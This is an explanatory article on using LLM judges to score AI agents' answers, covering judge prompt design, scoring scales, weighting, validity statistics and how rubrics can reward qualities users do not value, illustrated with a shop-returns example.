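# LLM judges for agent answers: how the prompt scores quality and how its rubric can depart from what users value

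## What an LLM judge measures and why agents are scored this way

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An AI agent uses an LLM to carry out a task that takes several steps. The model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a company database, reads the result, and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes or needs to ask the user something. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles the question "Where is my card?" at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The agent looks up the customer's address, queries the order system for tracking data, asks about the building if the card is missing, and can order a replacement. The bank writes the routine, but the model chooses which tool to call at each turn. Gupta and colleagues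 call the system a workflow if the developer's code makes that choice instead.

Many teams use a second language model, the judge, to help evaluate an agent's replies. The judge prompt, which is the text the judge receives, contains instructions, the material to score, the required output format and a rubric, which is the written list of criteria. The material is normally a transcript of the conversation, with or without the agent's tool calls. Most rubrics have several dimensions, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. The judge scores each one, and the team combines the scores into a composite score, usually a weighted average.

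Such a score can be skewed by rubric bias or judge bias. Rubric bias occurs when the rubric rewards qualities users don't want, such as long answers when customers want short ones. The score will then mislead even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly. Judge bias occurs when the judge model favours qualities the rubric doesn't mention, such as length. A better judge model may reduce judge bias, but it won't fix the rubric.

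### Why teams do not simply check the answer

The alternative to an LLM judge is to compare the agent's answer with a stored correct one. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE do this loosely, by counting the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. But a customer whose card is stuck in a depot could get a dozen good replies that share hardly any sentences, and a bad reply might differ from a good one only in the delivery date. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly object to these metrics because they measure wording, when a doctor needs to know whether the content is medically right.

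Exact matching can fail even when the answer is a number. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. Among other faults, the grading program rejected "96.12" because the answer key held "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

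For some tasks, a program can check the result without reading any prose. The guide calls this result the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Coding agents are easy to check this way because software tests either pass or fail, but they seem to be the exception. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and found that most had no fast automatic signal of success. The developers of an AI agent for insurance, for instance, learned of its mistakes long afterward, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

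People can grade answers instead, but experts are slow and expensive, and users, who cost nothing to ask, rarely respond. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. According to Anthropic, the users who do respond are self-selected and tend to report severe problems. A judge can score every conversation the same night, including unremarkable ones that no user would rate.

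In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of respondents with deployed agents used LLM judges, 74% used human checks and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages are rough because only 31 people answered the question. In the interviews Pan and colleagues also ran, every team that used a judge paired it with human review. Some teams sent experts the answers that the judge scored with low confidence, and spot-checked a random share of the rest.

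LLM judges now compare models, supply the reward signal for training them, and select synthetic training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field. A rubric that rewards the wrong thing can therefore affect the next model's training as well as the current model's scores.

### Three opinions of one answer

Suppose the card agent writes a courteous, complete, well-organised reply. The judge and a support analyst using the same rubric both give it 4 out of 5. The customer gives it one star because they wanted to know whether the card would arrive before a trip on Friday and could not find the answer, which was in the third paragraph.

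People often use the word "quality" for three separate quantities: the judge's score, the opinion of a human grader who applies the same rubric, and user satisfaction, which is the rating given by the person who asked. Teams usually test a judge by comparing it with human graders. Agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric as a person would, but it doesn't show whether users are satisfied, because the graders were answering the rubric's questions too.

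In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric against sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform. They argue that a human using the rubric would run into the same structural problem as the LLM. They also argue that the whole field validates its methods, including word-overlap metrics, trained scoring models, LLM judges and public voting sites, by their agreement with human judgments of the text, and that hardly anyone checks whether those judgments predict what users do next.

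### How teams learn what users think

Users can rate an answer with one click on the stars or thumbs beside it. In a customer satisfaction survey (CSAT), they rate how satisfied they were on a graded scale after the conversation. For the net promoter score (NPS), they rate how likely they are to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. The transactional net promoter score (tNPS) uses the same question straight after a support contact and is meant to reflect that contact more than the person's general feeling about the bank.

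Any of these measures can mislead when read alone. Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise tNPS by passing hard cases and angry customers to human staff, leaving the agent only the easy ones. This usually lowers the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a human, so it helps to track both.

Users also give opinions without being asked. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply from the coding assistant, treating messages like "this doesn't work, fix it now" as ratings. About 8% of turns expressed positive or negative sentiment, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The method mostly collects complaints, since 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the cases checked. Developers with more positive scores in the first month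 were slightly more likely to be using the tool in the second (correlation 0.15). Every signal of this type is also limited because users can be content with an answer that is subtly wrong.

An A/B test uses these signals to compare two versions of an agent. The team assigns users at random to one version or the other and compares the two groups' ratings or behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a difference beyond chance comes from the change itself and not from, say, a busier week. Anthropic says a test takes days or weeks and needs enough traffic, and the team must first release the new version to real people. Nubank began each variant at 1% of traffic.

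A team's labelled sample is the set of cases that have both a judge's score and either a user's rating or an outcome. This sample is always smaller than the team would like. At Google's rate of 0.6%, ten thousand answers would yield about sixty thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

### Measures of agreement and validity

Spearman correlation (ρ) measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and users' star ratings rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Correlations in practice tend to be lower. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which BLEU and a similar metric had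 correlations below 0.15 with human ratings of dialogue, while G-Eval, an early GPT-4 judge, reached 0.514 on summaries.

A judge can correlate strongly with a human grader, and the grader can correlate with users' ratings, without the judge correlating with those ratings. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with a grader's, and the grader's have a correlation of 0.4 with users' star ratings, the correlation between the judge's scores and the star ratings could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.76. High agreement with the grader narrows the range a little, but only a comparison with users' ratings can show where the judge falls within it.

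Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement on labels such as pass and fail, corrected for chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a grader each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same label to 84. Two raters who each passed 90% at random would agree on 82 on average, so κ is only 0.11. With a first-draft judge prompt at Nubank, two related models had a κ of 0.00 because one of them gave every answer the same label.

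A judge is reliable if it scores consistently, so one that gives the same transcript a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday is unreliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the social sciences the distinction between random error, which damages reliability, and systematic error, which damages validity. Averaging repeated scores reduces random error but not systematic error, so a judge can give the same score every time and still be wrong.

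Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it names. An "empathy" score that rises whenever a reply contains "I'm so sorry" measures apologies. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question alone, and whether it changes its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. Across seven judges and four subject areas, the judges scored 0.945 on the first test and 0.319 on the second. They mostly detected edits that made a claim broader but missed most that made it firmer, roughly like changing "may arrive" to "will arrive", a difference that a customer waiting for a card would notice.

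Criterion validity is the degree to which a score is associated with the external outcome it is meant to stand for. If conversations that score 5 get four or five stars no more often than conversations that score 2, the score has no criterion validity for satisfaction, however reliable it is. Chehbouni and colleagues use a scheme that includes a closely related concept, predictive validity. They class agreement with human graders as convergent validity, which is correlation with another measurement of the same thing. Any flaw in the human ratings also weakens this evidence, and they found many such flaws. Their example is fluency in SummEval, a standard set of graded summaries. The original graders had a definition and a scale from 1 to 5, but later studies of LLM judges changed or dropped the definition and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

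All of this depends on what the team set out to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, treats a measurement as valid when its scores can be interpreted in relation to a defined concept. A score for compliance with the bank's refund policy doesn't have to match customers' star ratings, but a score that the team reports as "how well we serve customers" does.

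### Two earlier steps: PARADISE and MT-Bench

Researchers were fitting automatic scores to users' opinions before today's language models existed. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) came from work at AT&T on telephone systems that, for example, read out train times. Evaluators then usually compared a system's responses with a key of reference answers, which tied the evaluation to one way of conducting the dialogue. Walker and colleagues wanted to compare systems that talked quite differently and to learn which differences mattered to callers.

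Their method was to measure how far each dialogue succeeded at its task, count its costs (the number of utterances, or the number spent repairing misunderstandings), and ask callers how satisfied they were. Linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others, then supplied the formula:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ is Cohen's kappa between the information exchanged and the information the task required, and each cᵢ is a cost. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from the callers' ratings rather than the designer's opinion of what should count.

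The paper illustrates this with invented data for 16 callers. Agent A confirms every detail and succeeds more often (mean κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its dialogues contain far more repairs, and callers rate it 2 on average, compared with 3.5 for Agent B. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Dialogue length drops out because it is highly correlated with repairs. Agent B performs better overall, but the difference is not statistically significant with so few callers. Walker and colleagues note that a team with the weights can predict satisfaction without collecting more ratings, and LLM judges appeal to teams today for much the same reason. They also warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without new tests.

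Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made LLM judges popular with MT-Bench, which they introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. When both sides chose a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time. Two humans agreed 81% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

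The better-known agreement figure leaves out ties, which removed 484 of 1,343 comparisons on the first-part answers. Agreement was lower with ties included, at 66% between GPT-4 and humans, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for guessing. This counts GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it flipped after the two answers swapped places. Agreement also depended on how closely matched the chatbots were, rising from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The versions of an agent that a team compares from one week to the next are usually closely matched.

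The students were grading answers to questions that the researchers had written. Zheng and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors ask their own questions, see replies from two unnamed models and vote on which is better. Across about 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. These votes come much closer to measuring user satisfaction, but they record only which of two replies was better, and both may have been useless to the person who asked. The study also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall preference instead of scoring each separately, so its agreement figures don't show how well judges agree with people when they use the weighted, many-part rubrics that teams have since written for their agents.

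## How a judge prompt is written and turned into a score

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent whether they can return opened headphones they have had for 40 days. The shop's team wants a judge to score the answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, structure and empathy, with equal weights. The team could use the complete prompt below, in which its software replaces the word in braces with the agent's answer.

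```
You score answers written by the support agent of an online
electronics shop. Its customers are members of the public.

QUESTION
Can I return headphones that I have opened? I got them 40 days ago.

EVIDENCE (results of the agent's tool calls)
Order record: one pair of headphones, delivered 40 days ago.
Returns policy: Customers can return unopened goods within 60 days
and opened goods within 30 days. The shop repairs or replaces faulty
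goods for two years.

ANSWER TO SCORE
{answer}

RUBRIC
Score each dimension from 1 to 5. Levels 2 to 4 lie in between.
Accuracy      1: contradicts the evidence on the main point
              5: every statement agrees with the evidence
Completeness  1: does not answer the question
              5: answers it, explains the rule, and covers
                 exceptions and other options
Structure     1: hard to follow
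              5: has an opening, clearly separated points and a closing
Empathy       1: cold or dismissive
              5: acknowledges the customer's feelings and is warm throughout
Write "N/A" if a dimension does not apply to this question.
Write "Unknown" if there is too little evidence to score it.

OUTPUT
For each dimension, give a one-sentence reason and then the score.
Return only JSON, with the keys accuracy, completeness, structure and
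empathy, each in this form: {"reason": "...", "score": ...}
```

The judge returns four reasons and four scores, and the software combines the scores using weights. The prompt leaves out the weights, so the team can change them without running the judge again.

### What each part is for

The opening lines tell the judge what the agent does and whom it serves. Without this context, the judge lacks a clear standard, because a two-line reply that suits a shop's chat window would be a poor legal memo. Some prompt writers also list biases to avoid here, but this offers weak protection. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told four open models to compare answers only on how well they followed formatting instructions, to be objective, and to ignore length. The models still tended to choose answers that the researchers had made wordier, more assertive or more flattering.

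The evidence matters most for accuracy. A judge that sees only the final answer can't check whether the shop's limit is 30 days or 60, so it has to rely on what shops usually do or on how confident the answer sounds, which can make its scores unreliable. In a sample grader for a refund agent, Anthropic has the judge check that the reply is grounded in the result of the agent's policy lookup, while ordinary code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund went through. The judge can see the tool calls without scoring their order. Anthropic found that tests of exact sequences were too rigid, because agents often find valid routes the designers hadn't thought of.

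A prompt can also require the judge to cite evidence. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, uses a scoring sheet with a field for the part of the transcript that supports each score. A criterion with no observable support gets 0. The LLM judge's scores exactly matched those of three psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they differed, the judge most often gave full credit (2) where the psychologists gave half credit (1).

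The dimensions and the descriptions of their levels come next. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a 1-to-5 judge prompt and measured how well the scores correlated with human ones. Without the criteria, the correlation fell from 0.666 to 0.591 with GPT-4o as the judge and from 0.641 to 0.555 with Llama 3.1 70B. The judges' consistency over five runs on the same test set hardly changed, so a team that checked only consistency would have missed this drop. Describing only levels 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, so the headphones prompt describes only those two.

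If the prompt doesn't define a score of 3, the judge will use its own convention. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive LLM judges on nine sets of human-labelled material. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, all three gave lower scores on average than the human raters. They think unstated rating conventions could explain this.

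A judge with no way to abstain has to produce a number even when it doesn't have enough information, so Anthropic recommends an "Unknown" option. The headphones prompt also has "N/A" for criteria that don't apply, as may be the case with empathy when the question is about opening hours. The two options are separate because they call for different responses from the team. If accuracy keeps coming back as "Unknown", the judge probably isn't receiving the policy, and someone needs to fix that.

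The prompt asks for the reason before the score because an LLM generates text in order, so a reason written after the score can't affect it. The benefit seems to be small when the rest of the prompt is good. In experiments by Yamauchi and colleagues, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 with written reasoning and 0.664 without it. When the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Written reasons also help people check the scores, but they may be rationalisations rather than a record of how the model reached its verdict.

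A fixed output format lets software read the judge's score. If the judge writes "a solid 4, maybe 4.5 for tone", the software may record the wrong number or drop the case. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites earlier findings that forcing a model to write JSON tends to hurt open-ended reasoning but doesn't harm classification and sometimes improves it. Scoring against described levels is closer to classification than to open-ended reasoning.

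Averaging several runs of the judge can also produce fractional scores without the prompt asking for them, such as a score between 4 and 5 when some runs give a 4 and others a 5. Yamauchi and colleagues ran the judge five times with some randomness and averaged the scores, which raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.635 for a single deterministic run to 0.666.

### Five points, a hundred points, or yes and no

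The evidence on numerical scales is mixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. People and models agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10, though the best scale differed between tasks. Each model's scores were consistent across scales on fairly objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less so on open-ended ones, such as judging chatbot answers. Changing the scale on open-ended tasks can therefore change which answers score well.

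Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found that the models' ratings were slightly closer to human ratings on 0–1 and 0–100 scales than on 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the problems. Judges using it overrated toxicity, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Rating single sentences is very different from scoring an agent's answers, so this result is at most a reason to avoid scales centred on zero.

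A finer scale may not produce finer distinctions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time.

The alternative is to split each dimension into criteria that the answer either meets or doesn't, such as "says that the 30-day limit has passed". *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on reports written by research agents, both with two verdicts (met or not met) and with a third, "partially". It measured their agreement with human experts using macro F1, which gives each possible verdict equal weight and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The gap is large, even though some of it arises because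 two options leave fewer ways to disagree.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for building LLM judges, includes a test that mixes yes/no and graded criteria. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones. It was within one step of the label on 85% to 93% of the graded items. After correction for chance, agreement was higher on the graded criterion "naturalness" than on factual accuracy (kappa of 0.72 against 0.64), although the two figures use different versions of kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and graded ones where the steps between levels are meaningful.

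That seems sensible for the headphones too, because whether the answer gets the 30-day rule right is a yes/no question, while warmth comes in degrees. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a judge's evaluations. Even the unhelpful items often overlapped with items people had written.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

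The headphones judge evaluates one answer at a time. The team could instead give it two answers, one from last week's agent and one from this week's, and have it choose the better one.

LLM judges are more easily swayed by an answer's wording when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had preferred less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The researchers also built pairs of equal quality. Separate scoring produced ties for 85% to 93% of these pairs, while direct comparison produced ties for only 2% to 7%.

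*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with two small GPT models as judges. The average scores they gave the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When told to pick a winner, they still picked one, but often chose the other answer when asked again.

Landesberg's results favour comparison. On 7,000 pairs of answers, scoring each answer separately produced ties 59.8% of the time, while comparing the two directly produced ties 3.9% of the time. Separate scoring achieved 21% of the possible gain over picking at random, and direct comparison achieved 61%. Both gains were raised by 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately unhelpful answer. A more telling result is that direct comparison picked the better answer about 78% of the time on 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured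 one answer.

Comparing two answers may push the judge to find a difference, which would reconcile these findings. This helps when there is a real difference but does harm when the answers differ only in style. A team comparing closely matched versions of an agent should therefore allow ties, run each pair in both orders, and distrust verdicts that change with the order.

Comparing answers in pairs can take more judgments than scoring each answer separately. The results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a team may have to compare every pair. For 20 versions of an agent, that means 190 comparisons per question instead of 20 scores. A live agent also gives each customer only one answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

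### One call for everything or one call per dimension

Anthropic has published advice on both sides of this choice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the judge for an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It scores five things:

- factual accuracy: whether the claims match the sources
- citation accuracy: whether the cited sources match the claims
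- completeness: whether the report covers everything the user asked for
- source quality: whether the agent preferred primary sources to weaker secondary ones
- tool efficiency: whether it used the right tools a reasonable number of times

Anthropic's developers tried using several judges to grade separate components, but found that a single call with one prompt, returning scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail grade, was the most consistent and agreed best with human judgments. In its 2026 guide, Anthropic instead suggests grading each dimension with a separate, isolated judge. It published no figures for either recommendation.

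The usual argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one dimension raises the scores on others. A judge that has just praised the headphones answer for its warmth may go easier on its facts. *Autorubric* makes a separate call for each criterion by default for this reason. Separate calls multiply the number of requests but raise the cost by much less, partly because providers can cache the text the requests share.

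*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch) compares LLM judges with cheap classifiers that return probabilities and write no text. The paper reaches the same conclusions whether the LLM judges score all the rubric's dimensions in one call or each dimension in a separate call. This suggests that the choice rarely changes the overall result, but a particular rubric could still produce a halo effect. A team can check for one by scoring a few dozen conversations both ways and seeing whether the dimension scores are more strongly correlated when they come from a single call.

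### General rubrics, rubrics for each question, and reference answers

The four dimensions in the headphones example would work for almost any support question, so they take little effort to apply. But they don't cover what a good answer to this question has to contain. A rubric written for the question could list those requirements, with criteria such as "mentions that the shop repairs or replaces faulty headphones".

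HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbot replies about health, uses both kinds. Some criteria are specific to one conversation, and another 34 are general "consensus" criteria. Originally, GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building clinical language models, replaced it with Gemma-4-31B. The new judge was more lenient on the specific criteria and stricter on the general ones, so no single correction could make its scores comparable with published results. Still, it agreed with physicians' labels slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672).

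ResearchRubrics relies entirely on rubrics written for each request. It has 101 research requests with 20 to 43 criteria each, 2,593 in all. One expert drafted each request and its rubric, a second worked with the first to revise them, and a third reviewed the result. Some criteria cover things the request never mentions but an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment. The best agent tested, from Google, earned 67.7% of the available credit.

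The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. No support team can do that for every customer's question, and having an LLM expand and rephrase the experts' criteria is a poor shortcut. When Sharma and colleagues tried it, the judge's agreement with human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points.

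Both benchmarks show what a question-specific rubric can catch, but not whether it matches human opinion better than a general rubric, because neither scored the same answers with a general rubric alone. A practical compromise is to write specific criteria for the few dozen questions customers ask most and use the general rubric for the rest.

A reference answer also tells the judge what a particular question requires. Yamauchi and colleagues found that removing it lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.638, while removing the criteria lowered it more. Removing both lowered it to 0.487, so each can partly compensate for the absence of the other.

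Reference answers help most when a question has one right answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges very hard exam questions along with the verified answers, and the judges marked an AI's responses correctly 96.5% of the time on average. The standard for "correct" came partly from agreement among the judges, which may inflate that figure. Users often ask a live agent open-ended questions, which rarely come with a reference answer, so the headphones judge gets the policy text instead.

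### From dimension scores to one number

The composite score is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖsₖ

Here sₖ is the score on dimension k, wₖ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the headphones case each weight is 0.25, so S is the plain average of the four scores.

If a dimension comes back as "N/A" or "Unknown", the usual remedy is to leave it out and rescale the remaining weights. With A as the set of dimensions that have scores, the formula becomes:

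S = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, summed over the dimensions in A

Suppose an answer gets 5, 4 and 3 on three dimensions and "N/A" on empathy. Leaving empathy out gives 12 / 3 = 4.0. If the software keeps each weight at 0.25 instead of rescaling it to 1/3, the result is 0.25 × 12 = 3.0, the same as scoring empathy 0 on a scale that starts at 1.

*Autorubric* offers four ways to handle an "Unknown" verdict (SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL), and its experiments mostly use SKIP, which leaves the criterion out of the score. Skipping can mislead when the judge abstains often. If a new version of an agent draws more "Unknown" verdicts on accuracy than the old one, its average depends more on structure and empathy, and the two versions' averages no longer measure the same thing. A team should therefore report how often each dimension went unscored.

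A weighted average also lets high scores offset a low one. An answer that scores 1 on accuracy and 5 on everything else has a composite of 4.0, even though it tells the customer something false. Anthropic mentions that a grader can instead require every check to pass, or combine that rule with a weighted threshold. The headphones team could, for example, fail any answer that scores below 4 on accuracy and average the rest.

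ResearchRubrics penalizes errors by giving them negative weights. Each criterion has a weight wᵢ from −5 to +5, and those at ±4 or ±5 are mandatory because they cover something essential or a severe error. The judge's verdict mᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the sum of wᵢmᵢ over all criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A report that satisfies criteria worth 5 and 3, partly satisfies one worth 4, and commits an error worth −4 scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Without the error it would score 0.83.

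By weighting the dimensions equally, the headphones team assumed that structure matters as much as accuracy. In PARADISE, the weights came from callers' satisfaction ratings. Equal weights also don't give the dimensions equal influence. If nearly every answer gets 5 for accuracy while empathy scores range from 1 to 5, empathy will largely determine which answers rank highest.

### Whether one configuration suits every task

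Rao and Callison-Burch used *Autorubric* to test whether a standard set of precautions helps every judge. They ran three models on 80 of the synthetic conversations. The default setup shuffled the answer options and showed the judge three worked examples. With this setup, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%.

| Change from the default | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
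|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | −0.6 points | −2.7 points | +2.1 points |
| No shuffling | −0.4 points | −4.3 points | +4.6 points |

Running the same model several times and combining the verdicts raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points, raised Llama's by 2 to 5 points and lowered GPT's by 2 to 4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that no single set of precautions helps everywhere. They ran each setup only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gaps between models are too large to be explained that way.

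Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that the choice of model mattered most. In their exam-marking test, longer and more detailed prompts hardly changed the judges' accuracy but changed the type of mistake they made. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a detailed one. A team that expands its judge prompt could therefore see its agent's pass rate fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

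One recommendation is to combine two or three different models, which brought average sentiment and toxicity scores over a third closer to human ratings. In the *Autorubric* test, however, a panel of all three models did worse than Gemini alone (57.1% against 60.4%), probably because it included Llama, whose agreement with the labels was no better than chance. A team should check each model alone against human scores before adding it to a panel. After any change to the model, scale or prompt, the team should also rescore a fixed set of old answers to see how much the scores have moved.

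## How a rubric comes to reward what users do not value

Suppose two versions of the shop's agent answer the customer who asks about returning opened headphones after 40 days. Answer A reads: "No, I'm afraid not. You can return opened headphones only within 30 days, and yours arrived 40 days ago." Answer B is 200 words long. It thanks the customer for getting in touch, sympathises, gives the rules for opened and unopened goods under separate headings, explains the repair policy and ends with good wishes. It also says that the headphones "may no longer be eligible" for return, although the policy clearly rules this out.

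| Dimension | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Structure | 3 | 5 |
| Empathy | 3 | 5 |
| Composite (equal weights) | 3.5 | 4.75 |

The customer wanted A. They asked a yes-or-no question, and after reading all of B they still aren't sure of the answer. But the judge applied the rubric correctly. B covers the exceptions, has a closing and is warm throughout, so a careful person using the same rubric would give much the same scores. The 1.25-point gap comes from several separate faults in the rubric.

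### A dimension that doesn't matter to users

Structure is the clearest example. The top score for structure requires an opening, separated points and a closing, which a two-sentence reply can't have and doesn't need. Someone following a ten-step repair guide might care about structure, but this customer doesn't. In the matchmaking study by Chen and colleagues, one dimension of the rubric was also unrelated to sales.

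A useless dimension may look harmless, since it should help good and bad answers equally. But it adds variation that has nothing to do with satisfaction, and this dilutes the dimensions that do matter. Suppose a rubric has k equally weighted dimensions whose scores Z₁ to Zₖ are independent of one another. Each is standardised, meaning that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so is user satisfaction. Z₁ has a correlation of r with satisfaction and the others have none. The composite is:

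C = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / k

Only Z₁ contributes to the covariance between C and satisfaction, which is therefore r/k. The variance of C is k × 1/k² = 1/k, so its standard deviation is 1/√k. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation:

corr(C, satisfaction) = (r/k) / (1/√k) = r/√k

A correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.2 with four dimensions and to 0.13 with nine, even though the judge scores the useful dimension as well as before.

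Dimension scores usually overlap, which weakens the effect. If all four correlate at 0.5 with one another, and the three besides accuracy relate to satisfaction only through accuracy (0.2 each), the composite correlates with satisfaction at 0.32. The effect is worse when the extra dimensions correlate negatively with satisfaction. For k independent dimensions, the composite's correlation is the sum of the separate correlations divided by √k, so one dimension at 0.4 and three at −0.1 give 0.05.

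In *SPLICE* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser rewrote a judge's rubric to bring the judge's scores on five criteria closer to human ratings. The new rubric labelled two of the criteria "descriptive only", with an instruction that low scores on them must not reduce the overall score. The starting rubric had made no such distinction, and nobody had pointed these criteria out to the optimiser. The ratings came from annotators, though, and a product's users might have picked out different criteria.

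### A quality that the rubric leaves out

Answer A's main strength is that its first word answers the question, but none of the rubric's four dimensions covers directness or the effort an answer saves the reader. Two answers that differ only in a quality the rubric omits get the same score, however the dimensions are weighted.

In a study of AI-written lesson activities, the rubric seems to have left out qualities that teachers valued. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, had 20 teachers score activities from three systems on four criteria: fit with the learning objectives, active learning, clarity about feedback and clarity about how students should interact. The systems averaged 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11, and the differences were not statistically significant. In their written comments, however, the teachers praised the first system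 for its creativity, real-world settings and ready-made worksheets that saved them work, none of which the rubric scored. An LLM judge using the same rubric gave every activity full marks on two of the four criteria, and its overall scores barely differed between systems.

Two results weaken the evidence that the rubric was missing a dimension. The teachers' scores agreed with one another no better than chance, which alone could hide a real difference. The LLM judge also gave all three systems nearly full marks on a longer rubric of 17 criteria, including real-world application and student interest, so naming the missing qualities might not have been enough.

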